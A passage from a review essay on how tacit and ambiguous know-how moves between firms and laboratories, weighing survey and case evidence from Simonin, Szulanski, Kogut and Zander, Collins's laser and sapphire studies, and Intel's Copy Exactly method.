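Full mediation could also arise because the questions on ambiguity and transfer overlapped. A firm that says it has assimilated its partner's process is very nearly saying that it understands how the process works. If the two sets of questions measured the same thing, the answers on transfer would add nothing to the answers on ambiguity, and no condition could show a direct effect on transfer. The overlap in the questionnaire is only partial, because a firm can understand a process and still depend on its partner to run it, and one question covers that reliance. But some of the link between ambiguity and transfer probably comes from asking similar things twice.

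Simonin tested the same seven conditions for marketing know-how and found that tacitness was consistently the most significant determinant of how well the know-how transferred. Marketing is a useful second case because anyone can see a competitor's advertisements, prices and shops, but the judgement behind them is harder to write down than a curing temperature. It would be surprising if tacitness mattered less here than in technology.

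Law (2014) argues in *The problem with knowledge ambiguity* that earlier researchers defined and measured knowledge ambiguity too narrowly, in terms of causal ambiguity or tacitness. This is a reason to be wary of Simonin's finding, because if a study measures ambiguity partly by how tacit the know-how is, tacitness will appear to be a strong cause of ambiguity whatever happens in the alliances. The objection applies only partly to Simonin. If the Indonesian questionnaire is a fair guide to his, he asked separately whether the know-how was codifiable and whether it was clear. But an executive who has just said that the partner's know-how isn't explicit is unlikely to then say that it is clear.

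Law proposes splitting ambiguity into two kinds. Component ambiguity is uncertainty about what the knowledge contains, and causal ambiguity, in Law's usage, is uncertainty about how to use it. A partner that doesn't know the glass has to warm up first suffers from component ambiguity. A partner that has the full list of steps but can't adapt them to its own glass suffers from causal ambiguity. A better manual would help the first partner but do little for the second. A survey with one or two questions on ambiguity can't distinguish between these problems, so it can't show how much better documents would help. Law's paper is theoretical and offers propositions for others to test.

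Simonin also looked for moderators, which are conditions that change the size of an effect. For technological know-how, the effects varied with the learning firm's collaborative know-how (its skill at running alliances), its capacity to learn and the age of the alliance. For marketing know-how, the effect of cultural distance depended on the firm's experience of collaborating, the effect of specificity depended on how long the alliance had lasted, and the effect of prior experience depended on the firm's size.

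The cultural result is easy to believe, since a firm on its tenth foreign alliance has probably met most of the usual misunderstandings. In the 1997 survey, Simonin found that firms got the greatest benefits from collaboration only after turning their experience into know-how about collaborating.

The link between firm size and prior experience is harder to explain and may be due to chance. Seven conditions and three moderators make 21 pairs. If Simonin tested them all at the usual 5 per cent level, about one would look significant even if none of the effects were real. He reports three, so they are probably not all due to chance, but the data alone do not show which are real.

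### Learning intent and learning capacity

The 1999 models are almost entirely about the know-how and the partner, and apart from prior experience, the learner appears only as a moderator. The 2004 model includes learning intent, which is how determined the firm is to acquire its partner's know-how, and learning capacity, which Simonin divides into three components. The resource-based component is the people and facilities a firm commits to learning, the incentive-based component is the rules and routines that lead staff to expect some reward for learning, and the cognitive-based component is staff's attitudes and beliefs about learning. To make room for these, the model keeps only tacitness and protectiveness as causes of ambiguity.

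Simonin found that learning intent was the most important driver of transfer and ambiguity the most important obstacle. So whether a tacit process transfers may depend on how much the other side wants to learn it. But intent is especially hard to measure after the fact, because managers whose firm learned a great deal from an alliance will tend to remember having planned to, while those whose firm learned nothing may decide that they only ever wanted access to a market.

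Simonin's 2004 paper treats protectiveness as one of two key causes of ambiguity, but in the 1999 paper it was not among the conditions that acted through ambiguity. If both papers use the same 147 questionnaires, the difference must come from which other variables are in the model. Tacitness is important in both.

The effects of protectiveness and learning capacity on what a firm learned depended on the firm's own culture of learning, its size, the legal form of the alliance, and whether the partners were competitors. Alliances between competitors are the closest match in these surveys to the situation of rival AI labs. A partner's protectiveness probably matters more when the partner is a rival, because a rival has more reason to hide important knowledge and the learner has more reason to look for it.

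### The Indonesian replication

Alamsyah and colleagues sent their questionnaire to 170 partners of one international oil company in Indonesia. All of these companies also had alliances with foreign firms, and the questions were about those alliances. Executives at 97 companies (57 per cent) replied, and 95 replies were usable. Nearly all the respondents were general managers, directors, vice-presidents or chief executives.

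The answers come from senior people at a rather mixed group of firms, with between 4 and 10,000 employees. The most common lines of business were trade and distribution (25 firms) and oil (23), while only 8 were manufacturers. The firms reported 40 marketing agreements, 30 joint ventures and 13 licences, but just 3 development agreements. Many of these alliances were probably not meant to transfer much technology.

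The table below shows the results. Dividing an estimate by its t-value gives its standard error, and two standard errors either side of the estimate give a rough 95 per cent range. The last column marks the five conditions whose effects ambiguity fully mediated in Simonin's study of technological know-how.

| Effect | Estimate | t-value | Rough 95% range | One of Simonin's five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
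| Tacitness on ambiguity | 0.43 | 1.95 | −0.01 to 0.87 | Yes |
| Specificity on ambiguity | 0.30 | 2.04 | 0.01 to 0.59 | No |
| Complexity on ambiguity | −0.24 | −1.63 | −0.53 to 0.05 | Yes |
| Prior experience on ambiguity | −0.30 | −3.01 | −0.50 to −0.10 | Yes |
| Protectiveness on ambiguity | 0.21 | 1.11 | −0.17 to 0.59 | No |
| Cultural distance on ambiguity | −0.13 | −1.32 | −0.33 to 0.07 | Yes |
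| Organisational distance on ambiguity | 0.28 | 1.32 | −0.14 to 0.70 | Yes |
| Ambiguity on transfer | −0.32 | −4.28 | −0.47 to −0.17 | |

The clearest result is the last, that firms reporting more ambiguity reported less transfer, though the relationship is modest. If the estimates are on a standardised scale, ambiguity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in transfer. In the example above, general satisfaction with the alliance could produce a relationship of about that size by itself.

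Tacitness has the largest estimate of the seven conditions, but its range just includes zero. Alamsyah and colleagues normally require a t-value of at least 2, but they count tacitness as confirmed at 1.95, taking the reliability of the measure into account. This is defensible, because the theory predicted the direction in advance and a one-sided test needs only about 1.65. But the answers to their two questions on tacitness did not agree especially well, with a reliability of 0.63 against their target of 0.70. The Indonesian data therefore support Simonin's main finding on tacitness, though not strongly.

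Specificity mattered in Indonesia, but complexity, cultural distance and organisational distance, which all mattered in Simonin's study, did not reach significance. With only 95 firms, some of these differences mean very little. The range for organisational distance runs from slightly negative to 0.70, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one larger than that of tacitness. The result for complexity differs more clearly from Simonin's, because the estimate is negative instead of positive and nearly all of its range is below zero. Alamsyah and colleagues suggest that complexity in Indonesian business lies more in administration and decision-making than in the work itself. Another possible explanation is that a single question about techniques is a poor measure of complexity.

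They attribute the weak results for protectiveness and cultural distance to the kind of alliance. The foreign partners did not see the Indonesian firms as competitors, so they had little reason to hide anything, and most managers on both sides spoke good English. If this is right, we can learn little about rivals from the result on protectiveness.

Prior experience has a clear effect, but it is less clear what kind of experience is meant. Alamsyah and colleagues introduce it as the learner's earlier knowledge of the field, which is close to absorptive capacity, but they discuss the result as experience of working in alliances. A firm that has coated glass for years without partners would have a lot of the first and little of the second.

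They conclude that ambiguity mediates the effects in Indonesia, as it did in Simonin's study. Their model can't really establish this, because it has no direct links from the seven conditions to transfer and so couldn't detect a direct effect. The only evidence for mediation is that the model as a whole fits the data, and the fit is fair. If the model were exactly right, a mismatch at least as large as the one they found would turn up in about one sample in ninety. Most of their other measures of fit are close to the usual standards, though some fall short. They also estimated 58 parameters from 95 questionnaires, which is a lot for a sample that small.

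The tests of moderators are weaker still, because each one splits the sample in half. Alamsyah and colleagues use a rule of thumb of five respondents per question, which requires 80 for 16 questions, but the test of collaborative skill, for example, compared groups of 48 and 46. Collaborative skill, learning capacity and trust made no significant difference, although Simonin had found that the first two did. The test of trust had almost no chance of finding an effect, because even the low-trust group scored 15.4 out of 18 on average.

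The age of the alliance did make a difference (p = 0.025). The younger alliances had lasted 3.8 years on average and the older ones 16.5. Alamsyah and colleagues conclude that time reduces ambiguity, but they tested whether the eight effects in the table, taken together, were the same in both groups. At least one effect probably differs, but the test doesn't show which, and it doesn't compare how much ambiguity the two groups reported. It was also one of four such tests, and the chance that at least one of four would pass at the 5 per cent level by luck is about 19 per cent.

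Even if older alliances do have less ambiguity, time together may not be the reason. Partners who can't understand each other's know-how are likely to part within a few years, so the alliances that last sixteen years may be the ones in which that know-how was never very confusing.

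## Do other studies find that tacit and complex know-how moves badly?

In Simonin's surveys, the same executive judged both the know-how and how well it transferred, so the executive's mood could have affected every answer. Other researchers have used measures that mood affects less, such as what a company spent on setting up a foreign plant, how soon it did so and whether it owned the plant. Most of them find that know-how moves slowly and expensively when it is hard to write down or teach. There is less evidence on complexity and less still on rivals, but one study found that different factors determined how fast know-how reached rivals and how fast firms transferred it themselves.

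### The cost of moving a technology

Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, estimated the value of the resources a company needs to get a manufacturing technology working in another country. He was testing a view common among economists in the 1970s, that technical knowledge is a public good, meaning one more firm can use it at no extra cost. On that view, a company that knows how to make a product can open a second plant abroad and pay only for the buildings and machines.

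Kogut and Zander (2003), in *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation*, report that his estimates of transfer costs for 27 projects ranged from 2 to 59 per cent of total costs. They add that little of this was obviously due to legal fees or to protecting the technology. Most of it went on codifying complex knowledge and teaching it to the recipient.

The wide range matters more here than an average, because it shows that some know-how is nearly a public good and some is very far from one. Transfers cost less when the company had moved the technology before, the recipient was experienced, the technology was older, or more firms already used something similar. Kogut and Zander read these factors as signs of how tacit the technology was. That is plausible, but Teece didn't measure tacitness. An older technology may also cost less to move because equipment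 makers have learned to sell the machines ready to run.

Hurrying a transfer raises the cost further. Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, used data on twenty projects in which companies set up plants abroad with American technology to estimate how much more a company pays to finish sooner. The estimates are elasticities, so a value of 1.5 would mean that finishing 10 per cent sooner costs roughly 15 per cent more. The elasticities were higher for technology that nobody had yet commercialised, where one would expect the least to be written down.

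### Difficulty inside one company

Secrecy can explain why know-how moves badly between firms, but it is a weaker explanation within a single firm. Yet Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, reports often finding one unit performing twice as well as a comparable unit in the same company, and occasionally ten times as well. He calls the difficulty of moving know-how within a firm "internal stickiness".

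Szulanski surveyed eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox, about 122 transfers of 38 practices. The practices included software development procedures and a method of assigning costs to activities. For each transfer he sent one questionnaire to the unit that already had the practice (the source), one to the unit adopting it (the recipient) and one to a third party. He got back 271, or 61 per cent.

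He scored the difficulty of each transfer in five ways. One covered the outcome: delays, overspending and disappointed recipients. The other four each covered problems at one stage: before the decision to transfer, between the decision and the first day of use, from then until results were satisfactory, and while the practice was becoming routine. He also scored nine possible barriers.

To connect the two sets he used canonical correlation, which gives every score a weight and chooses the weights so that two totals correlate as strongly as possible:

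difficulty total = v₁ × outcome + v₂ × initiation + … + v₅ × integration

barrier total = w₁ × causal ambiguity + w₂ × unproven know-how + … + w₉ × poor relationship

The two totals had a correlation of 0.87, so they shared about 75 per cent of their variation. The weights on the barriers were as follows.

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.53 |
| Causal ambiguity | 0.34 |
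| Laborious and distant relationship | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Unsupportive organisation | 0.10 |
| Know-how unproven | 0.09 |
| Source seems unreliable | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| Recipient lacks the ability to keep up a new practice | −0.25 |

Szulanski concludes that units fail to learn from each other more because they don't know how than because they don't want to. Managers usually blame failed transfers on jealousy between divisions, poor incentives and a dislike of other people's ideas, and in his view they are mostly wrong.

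The ranking of the top three barriers is fairly solid. Only 87 of the 271 questionnaires were complete enough for the main analysis, but when Szulanski dropped the outcome score, which many people had left blank, he could use 142, and the same three barriers ranked highest. The smaller weights changed, and he warns that the sample is probably too small to estimate them precisely.

However, the scores overlap in what they measure. The score for early difficulty includes the statement that the source could easily explain how it got its results, and the score for ambiguity includes the statement that people know why a given action leads to a given outcome. Somebody who rejects the second will nearly always reject the first, so part of the link between ambiguity and difficulty comes from how the scores were built. The link between absorptive capacity and difficulty has the same problem, since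 the difficulty scores include whether the recipient knew what to ask. A similar overlap weakened Simonin's results. Szulanski's ambiguity score also includes whether useful manuals exist, so it can't separate know-how that nobody has written down from know-how that nobody understands.

The sample could well explain the low weight on the source's motivation (only 0.05). Szulanski accepted only companies that had strong incentives to transfer good practices, were trying to do so and regarded it as a priority. If nearly every source in a sample is fairly willing, differences in willingness will explain very little, even if an outright refusal would matter a lot. The way the score for early difficulty was constructed can't explain the low weight, because the score includes a statement about the source's reluctance to share, which should have pushed the weight up.

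Unlike Szulanski, Morten Hansen scored complexity separately in *The Search-Transfer Problem* (1999), a study of 120 product-development projects in 41 divisions of a large electronics company. He measured how long each project took, which is a better measure than opinions of how much a team had learned. Weak ties to other divisions, meaning distant and infrequent contact, sped up projects when the know-how was simple but slowed them down when it was highly complex.

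Hansen's explanation is that finding know-how and moving it are different tasks. A team can keep up many distant contacts, which help it discover that another division has solved a problem. Hearing about a simple solution may be enough, but a complex one usually requires a close relationship with the people who worked it out. So how much complexity slows a transfer depends a lot on the channel. This fits Szulanski's finding that a distant relationship was a major barrier to transfer, though a good relationship may partly result from a transfer that went well.

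A transfer's difficulty may also depend on when a firm uses each channel, the subject of *Overcoming Stickiness* (Szulanski, Ringov and Jensen, 2016). Szulanski's four stages of transfer suggest why it might. Before the decision to transfer, the main risk is choosing a practice that nobody can explain or that doesn't suit the recipient. Once the recipient is using the practice, it may make changes against expert advice that create new problems. Szulanski describes the weeks after first use as a brief window to fix such problems. An expert who arrives later may have to undo habits as well as teach the practice, while a manual may be adequate for routine use by then.

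### What companies keep in-house

A company that wants to make its product in another country can transfer the know-how to a subsidiary it owns or to someone else, usually under licence. In an article first published in 1993, Kogut and Zander use this choice as evidence when they argue that companies exist largely because they are good at moving know-how that is hard to express. If they are right, a company should transfer such know-how to its subsidiaries and license out the rest.

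They started from a list of 100 major Swedish innovations, kept those from after 1960 and found engineers who knew the history of 44 of them. They received completed questionnaires for 35, including a ball bearing from SKF, a telephone exchange from Ericsson and several drugs. The companies had transferred the manufacture of these products abroad 82 times. In 41 cases the recipient was a wholly owned subsidiary, and in the other 41 it was a licensee (26), a joint venture (12) or a company with some other contract (3).

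This design complements Simonin's because Kogut and Zander asked the people who had the know-how, whereas he asked the learners. Ownership of the foreign plant is also a matter of record, so they didn't have to rely on anyone's opinion of how much the recipient had learned.

The engineers rated how easily the company could write the manufacturing know-how down, how easily new staff could learn it and how complex it was. Kogut and Zander then estimated a logit model, which predicts the chance p that the recipient was a wholly owned subsidiary:

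ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant − 0.32 × codifiability − 0.21 × teachability + 0.26 × complexity + two further terms

The other terms were the technology's age and the number of earlier transfers, which are similar to variables Teece had used. Neither had a significant effect once the model included the main three. To make the three main coefficients easier to read, each row of the table compares a technology one standard deviation above average on one trait with an average technology that has an even chance of staying in-house.

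| Trait | Odds of a wholly owned subsidiary | Chance, from a starting point of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to write down | multiplied by 0.49 | 33% |
| Easier to teach | multiplied by 0.47 | 32% |
| More complex | multiplied by 1.86 | 65% |

These effects are large but imprecisely estimated. For codifiability, the chance ranges from about 21 to 47 per cent within two standard errors of the estimate. That range is probably too narrow, because the 82 transfers involve only 35 innovations. Transfers of the same innovation share one set of ratings, so the effective sample is smaller than 82.

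The result for complexity needs particular care because of how Kogut and Zander measured it. They define complexity in much the usual way, but their measure adds up the importance of four types of manufacturing process, such as shaping materials and assembling parts. This gives some idea of how many parts the know-how has, but little idea of how strongly those parts depend on one another, which is what made copying hard in Rivkin's model.

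A company might also keep hard-to-teach know-how in-house for reasons other than the difficulty of teaching it. Kogut and Zander point out that such know-how tends to be new and hard to imitate, and that it can be a platform for entering later markets. A company would want to keep know-how like that even if a licensee could learn it quickly. Kogut and Zander's data can't distinguish the two explanations because they don't include detailed information on the recipients.

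They tried grouping joint ventures with subsidiaries, and the results became weaker. One reason may be that the groups were then unequal, with 53 cases in one and 29 in the other. They prefer the explanation that some boundary between the partners' knowledge remains even in a joint venture. With only 12 joint ventures, this is little more than a suggestion, but it is consistent with the trouble Simonin's alliances had.

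According to a summary by IESE, a Spanish business school, Mendi's study of agreements between Spanish companies and their foreign parents found a similar pattern. Affiliated companies were more likely than unaffiliated ones to trade know-how, including tacit know-how.

### What speeds transfer and what speeds imitation

In Zander and Kogut (1995), *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, the same two researchers studied how quickly know-how moved. The Swedish questionnaire let them compare how long a company took to transfer the manufacture of its product with how long competitors took to imitate the product.

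They expected to find the dilemma Winter described, in which know-how that is easier to teach is also easier to steal. If so, the traits that shorten the time to transfer should also shorten the time to imitation.

As expected, know-how transferred faster when the company had codified more of it and when it was easier to teach. They do not single out complexity as affecting speed, although in their other article it made a company more likely to use its own subsidiary.

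For imitation, they found two different determinants:

| | What affected the speed |
|---|---|
| Transfer by the company itself | How far the know-how was codified; how easy it was to teach |
| Imitation by competitors | How common knowledge of the manufacturing processes was among competitors; how continuously the company improved the product or process |

Neither codification nor ease of teaching is on the second list. The lens firm's partner struggles with the coating process because of how well it has been written down and taught, and according to Zander and Kogut that doesn't determine how soon a competitor catches up. The partner's difficulty is therefore not a good reason to think the process is safe from imitation. If most lens makers already cure films in much the same way, the process could be very hard to teach to a newcomer and still give little protection against an established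 competitor.

The owner also has much less control over the second list. It can write a better manual whenever it wants, but it can't take back what the whole industry already knows. It can, however, keep improving, so that a competitor that needs two years to match this year's lens will match one the leader has stopped making. Reed and DeFillippi similarly argued that protection fades unless the owner keeps investing.

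A technology that is widespread in an industry may be both cheaper to share and quicker to copy. Absorptive capacity would explain this, because recipients and imitators already know most of what they need. Teece found that transfers cost less when more firms already used a similar technology, which is close to what Zander and Kogut mean by "common" knowledge. Kogut and Zander also cite a 1981 study by Contractor, who found that licensing becomes more frequent as more firms use a technology.

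The contrast between the lists may be less sharp than it looks, because with 35 innovations at most, a trait can easily miss significance by chance. Suppose codification speeds transfer by 0.32 and imitation by 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.13. The first effect is about 2.5 standard errors from zero and passes the usual test, while the second is about 1.5 and fails. But the gap between them is 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.18, so the data would give no good reason to think the effects differ. Showing that codification matters more for transfer than for imitation requires testing the difference directly.

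A competitor can also imitate a product without learning the know-how behind it. For example, it can hurt the lens firm's sales by bringing out a similar lens made with its own process, without learning anything about the firm's coating. The drugs among the Swedish innovations may have been as easy to copy as aspirin was, even if their manufacturing methods were highly tacit. Including such products should weaken any link between tacit methods and slow imitation. The result is therefore better evidence that tacitness does little to protect a firm's market than that it does little to protect the know-how itself.

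The weakness that matters most for written exchanges is that the companies presumably kept their manuals to themselves. Codification can hasten imitation only if the codified knowledge reaches a competitor, so it will appear harmless when manuals stay private. Zander and Kogut's result suggests that writing things down for one's own staff is fairly safe, but it doesn't show that a competitor would learn little from being sent the manual.

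### Willing senders and surviving projects

Apart from the figures on imitation, all of these results concern senders who wanted the transfer to work, or at least had agreed to it. They also mostly concern transfers that were carried out. Teece measured the cost of successful transfers, so his figures leave out projects that collapsed because nobody could teach the process. Szulanski says he had trouble finding problematic or abandoned transfers. The Swedish list consists of major innovations, and in all 82 cases the company transferred the manufacture.

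This probably makes the studies understate how badly tacit and ambiguous know-how moves, since the worst cases are the most likely to be missing. It should also make them understate the effect of reluctance, because a unit that refuses to share leaves no transfer to study. We therefore can't tell from the missing cases whether ambiguity or reluctance is the larger obstacle in general, only that Szulanski's ranking applies to companies where most people were trying to share.

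Much of the evidence also relies on people's own reports of difficulty. A 2008 meta-analysis by Raymond van Wijk, Justin Jansen and Marjorie Lyles, covering transfer both within and between organisations, found that ambiguity was associated with less transfer. Combining studies reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that the studies share, as they would if managers' satisfaction coloured their answers in every survey. Teece's costs and Hansen's project times therefore add more to Simonin's results than another questionnaire of the same kind would.

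Little of this evidence applies to a sender that wants to keep its know-how to itself. Szulanski's weight of 0.05 for an unmotivated source describes colleagues and should not be applied to competitors. Simonin's results on protectiveness are somewhat more relevant, since some of the partners were competitors, but they rest on the learners' own judgement. In Kogut and Zander's data, the owner of the know-how chose every recipient.

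Only the times to imitation involve companies the owner would have liked to keep out. They reflect every route a competitor could use, including taking the product apart, hiring staff, asking suppliers and doing its own research, so they measure the combined delay from all obstacles and not how much of it was due to tacitness.

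## How does tacit know-how cross between organisations when it does?

Zander and Kogut's data can't show whether documents alone would have been enough for a competitor. To find that out, a researcher has to trace who read what and who visited whom. Harry Collins did this in the early 1970s for a small group of laboratories trying to build the same laser.

### The TEA laser

The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser is a carbon dioxide laser that runs at ordinary atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, an electric current tends to pass through the gas as a spark-like arc, but the laser needs an even discharge. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by firing very short pulses across the laser instead of along it, and had a working device early in 1968. It kept the work secret for two years. Most British physicists first heard of it from a short note in *New Scientist* in January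 1970, and the first journal article came out that June.

By the summer of 1971, Collins had located seven British laboratories that had built or were building the TEA laser (*The TEA Set*, 1974). He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. The equipment was ordinary and cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simple version could build another in a few days.

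Much had been published by then, and about thirteen papers a quarter cited the original article. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Collins mapped twelve main transfers of information, four of which involved a longer stay, such as a student placement. The person sharing the know-how also had to have built a working laser. Scientists told Collins of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one work.

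This is the closest thing we have to a historical test of written exchange, and text did badly, though the text was rather poor. The early articles were mostly claims to have got there first, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists also withheld information in person. A common tactic was to answer every question truthfully but volunteer nothing, which works well against a visitor who does not know what to ask.

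Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because visits often failed even when the host was open. The hosts did not fully understand their own lasers. One scientist had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. Another noticed that the success of a laser in someone else's laboratory depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. Collins describes a similar case in a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. A builder working from a circuit diagram naturally puts the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode is then too long, so its inductance is too high and the laser doesn't work. Anyone who had been to a working laboratory would have seen the capacitor held up close to the electrode on a metal frame.

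The documents could also mislead people by being too precise. One laboratory supplied the shape of its electrodes as a set of equations and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. A British group found the machining impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The equations were correct, but readers could not tell from them that such accuracy was unnecessary, and the laboratory that sent them may not have known either.

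The study is small, and Collins says he chose a field unusually well suited to showing tacit knowledge, because it was new and experimental. A laboratory that had succeeded from the papers alone would have undermined his finding, so he looked for one by writing to every physics department in the country, checking grant applications and searching for papers that cited the originals. He found only laboratories already on his list.

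Collins also found one much better document, a later article with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, and began by phoning the authors to ask whether the stated tolerances were correct. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know how the attempt had turned out.

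Competition shaped who learned from whom. Most of the British laboratories went for help to the same government defence laboratory, which was so far ahead that it had nothing to fear from helping them. The other six hardly helped one another, although several could have given useful help. When they learned from Collins's interviews who else was working on the laser, none of them got in touch.

### Sapphire

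Deliberate gaps in the text matter less in Collins's later study, because much of what the readers lacked was already in print. For about twenty years a team at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire has an extremely high quality factor, or Q, which measures how slowly a vibrating object loses energy. Physicists who were building detectors for gravitational waves wanted such a material for their mirrors. For a crystal ringing at frequency f,

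Q = π × f × τ

where τ is the time the vibration takes to die down to about 37 per cent of its starting size. The crystals vibrated roughly 40,000 times a second, so the highest Russian figure, 400 million, means a τ of about 53 minutes. The best that anyone outside Moscow had managed was about 50 million, or less than seven minutes.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a group at Glasgow University that was trying to close this gap. In the summer of 1998 its members spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The group spent three more weeks on a crystal the Russian had left behind, suspending it in twenty different ways, but measured no Q above 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He came back with another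 crystal, and after a further week of work the group measured a Q of over 100 million in June 1999.

The Glasgow group was missing several things, but it already knew that the thread holding the crystal needs a little grease. The Russian applied the grease by running the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and people who retell the story usually treat this as the one trick nobody had thought to mention.

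| Part of the method | Glasgow before the visits | The Russian's practice | What was in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Pumped for about 2½ hours before each run | Half the time, with the best vacuum saved for the final run | Papers rarely report the vacuum in trial runs |
| Length of thread | Long, as in a full-size detector | As short as possible | A 1985 book had a drawing, but it looked like a rough diagram |
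| Clamp | Principle known | Tiny, repeated adjustments | Its importance, but not how much care it needed |
| Grease | A laboratory grease | Lard or skin grease, judged by eye | The 1985 book recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat |
| Patience | Accepted a value after a morning of similar readings | Kept varying the set-up for days | Nothing, by convention |

Only the vacuum and the patience were things nobody had thought to mention. The Russians had published a good deal about the other rows in a book available in English, but a reader couldn't tell how seriously to take it. "Clamp carefully" is true, but it doesn't help much until one has seen how much care is needed. Most of this would count as relational knowledge in Collins's later scheme, since somebody could have written it down with enough effort. The right amount of grease may be an exception. One of the Glasgow physicists said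 there was "a feel for what's enough", and judged it from the look of the band that the thread left on the crystal.

A few days in Moscow also convinced the Glasgow group that the Russians' result was real. They had not yet seen a single high reading, but they trusted the figures enough to keep working through months of failure. Collins quotes another physicist as saying that the helium-neon laser takes so much patience to start that nobody would believe in it without knowing it could work.

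Some of this know-how could be written down. Collins suggests that scientists should report how hard a result was to get, and offers a sample entry: 165 runs of about a day each over 17 months the first time, and now about seven runs of two hours each. A reader who had failed thirty times would learn from this that thirty failures mean very little. The entry would take only two sentences to write, and would most help someone who already had the equipment and was about to give up.

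Pinch (2013), who had written with Collins about measuring skill, questions the conclusions Collins draws from some of his examples. Pinch also sees a tension with Collins's idea of the experimenters' regress. According to this idea, scientists who dispute a result can't agree on which experiments were done properly without first agreeing on what the result should be. The problem is small for lasers, since anyone can see whether one works, but it was serious for sapphire until June 1999, because a low reading in Glasgow could have meant either that the Glasgow team lacked the skill or that the Moscow claim was wrong.

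### People

In both studies, know-how moved mainly when people did. Statistical evidence for this comes from universities that license inventions to companies. *Proofs and Prototypes for Sale* (Jensen and Thursby, 2001) surveyed the licensing offices of 62 American universities. Only 12 per cent of the inventions were ready for practical use when a company licensed them, and the offices thought that 71 per cent could succeed commercially only if the inventor helped. Licensing staff have some interest in stressing the inventor's role, but 71 per cent is still a high figure.

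Jensen and Thursby also show why the form of payment matters. Suppose the inventor would need £20,000 to make a few months of helping the company worthwhile, and that her help raises the chance of a successful product from zero to a quarter. A lump sum paid on signing, however large, gives her no reason to help, since she keeps it either way. A royalty gives her a reason if it would bring her more than £80,000 when the product succeeds, because a quarter of £80,000 is £20,000. So a company that buys every document and the legal right to use them may still not get the know-how unless the person who has it gains from passing it on.

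Agrawal (2006), in *Engaging the inventor*, examined 124 licence agreements for inventions from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A third of the companies did not involve the inventor. Those that worked directly with the inventor were more likely to turn the invention into a product, and did better with it. The result held under various statistical controls, though companies may also take more trouble to involve the inventor when they already expect the product to do well. Agrawal calls the inventor's knowledge "latent", meaning that it could be written down but has not been. This is tacitness in the economists' sense, and transferring the knowledge still took a person.

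The best-known evidence on people as carriers of know-how comes from biotechnology. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to cut and recombine DNA, and for some years few scientists could use the technique well. Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Marilynn Brewer identified 327 "star" scientists, whom NBER's *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology* defines as those with more than 40 genetic-sequence discoveries by 1990, or at least 20 articles reporting them. In a 1998 *American Economic Review* article, they found that when and where new American biotechnology companies started depended largely on how many stars were actively publishing nearby. In a press release on Newswise, Brewer called these scientists crucial to getting the technology from laboratories into business.

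Published articles alone were not enough, or companies could have started anywhere with access to them. *Virtuous Circles of Productivity*, a working paper from the same project, reports that the stars were fairly protective of their ideas at first and tended to collaborate within their own institutions. It concludes that companies needed their own scientists to work with stars at the bench. This evidence is limited because a star has talent as well as know-how, a company may want the talent more, and counting stars in a region doesn't separate the two.

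### Shared organisations

A company can also set up a joint organisation with its partner, where staff from both work together for years. David Mowery, Joanne Oxley and Brian Silverman studied such alliances in 1996 using patents, which cite the earlier patents they build on. If 2 per cent of a company's citations are to its partner's patents before the alliance and 4 per cent are afterwards, the company has probably moved closer to its partner's technology.

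"Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer" (Mowery, Oxley and Silverman, 1996) found that alliances in which the partners shared ownership, such as equity joint ventures, led to more transfer than alliances based on a contract alone. Absorptive capacity also helped explain how much was transferred. But in a substantial number of alliances the partners' technologies moved further apart, which suggests that each partner used the alliance to rely on the other's skills and specialise in its own.

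This measure doesn't rely on managers rating their own learning, which weakened Simonin's surveys. But patents are codified knowledge, so a rising citation rate shows that two companies are working on more similar things, and we have to infer that tacit know-how moved too. Companies may also choose a joint venture when they already intend to share a lot. Even so, the result fits Kogut and Zander's finding that companies tended to keep hard-to-teach know-how inside organisations they owned.

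### A working example

Sending an expert is not enough when nobody in the organisation knows which details matter. Intel used a method it called "Copy Exactly" to move a chip-making process from its development plant to its other factories. Engineers reproduced the original plant's equipment, settings and procedures down to small details, even those they saw no reason for. They could depart from the original only if copying was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. Intel adopted the method after factories that made their own improvements during a transfer had trouble matching the original plant's results.

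In *Replication as Strategy* (2001), Sidney Winter and Gabriel Szulanski make a general case for this approach, with chains such as McDonald's in mind. They argue that a business formula is a set of interdependent routines, partly tacit, which a company discovers by operating it. A manual captures only some of that, so the company should keep a working outlet as a template and copy it closely before allowing any changes. As in Rivkin's model, a single well-meant improvement can ruin a set of choices that depend on each other.

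A working example also helps to fix mistakes. If the new plant's chips are worse, its engineers can compare the two plants machine by machine until they find the difference, without needing a theory of why it matters. The British group built what it thought was an exact copy of another laboratory's laser. When the copy didn't work, the group could not explain why and gave up.

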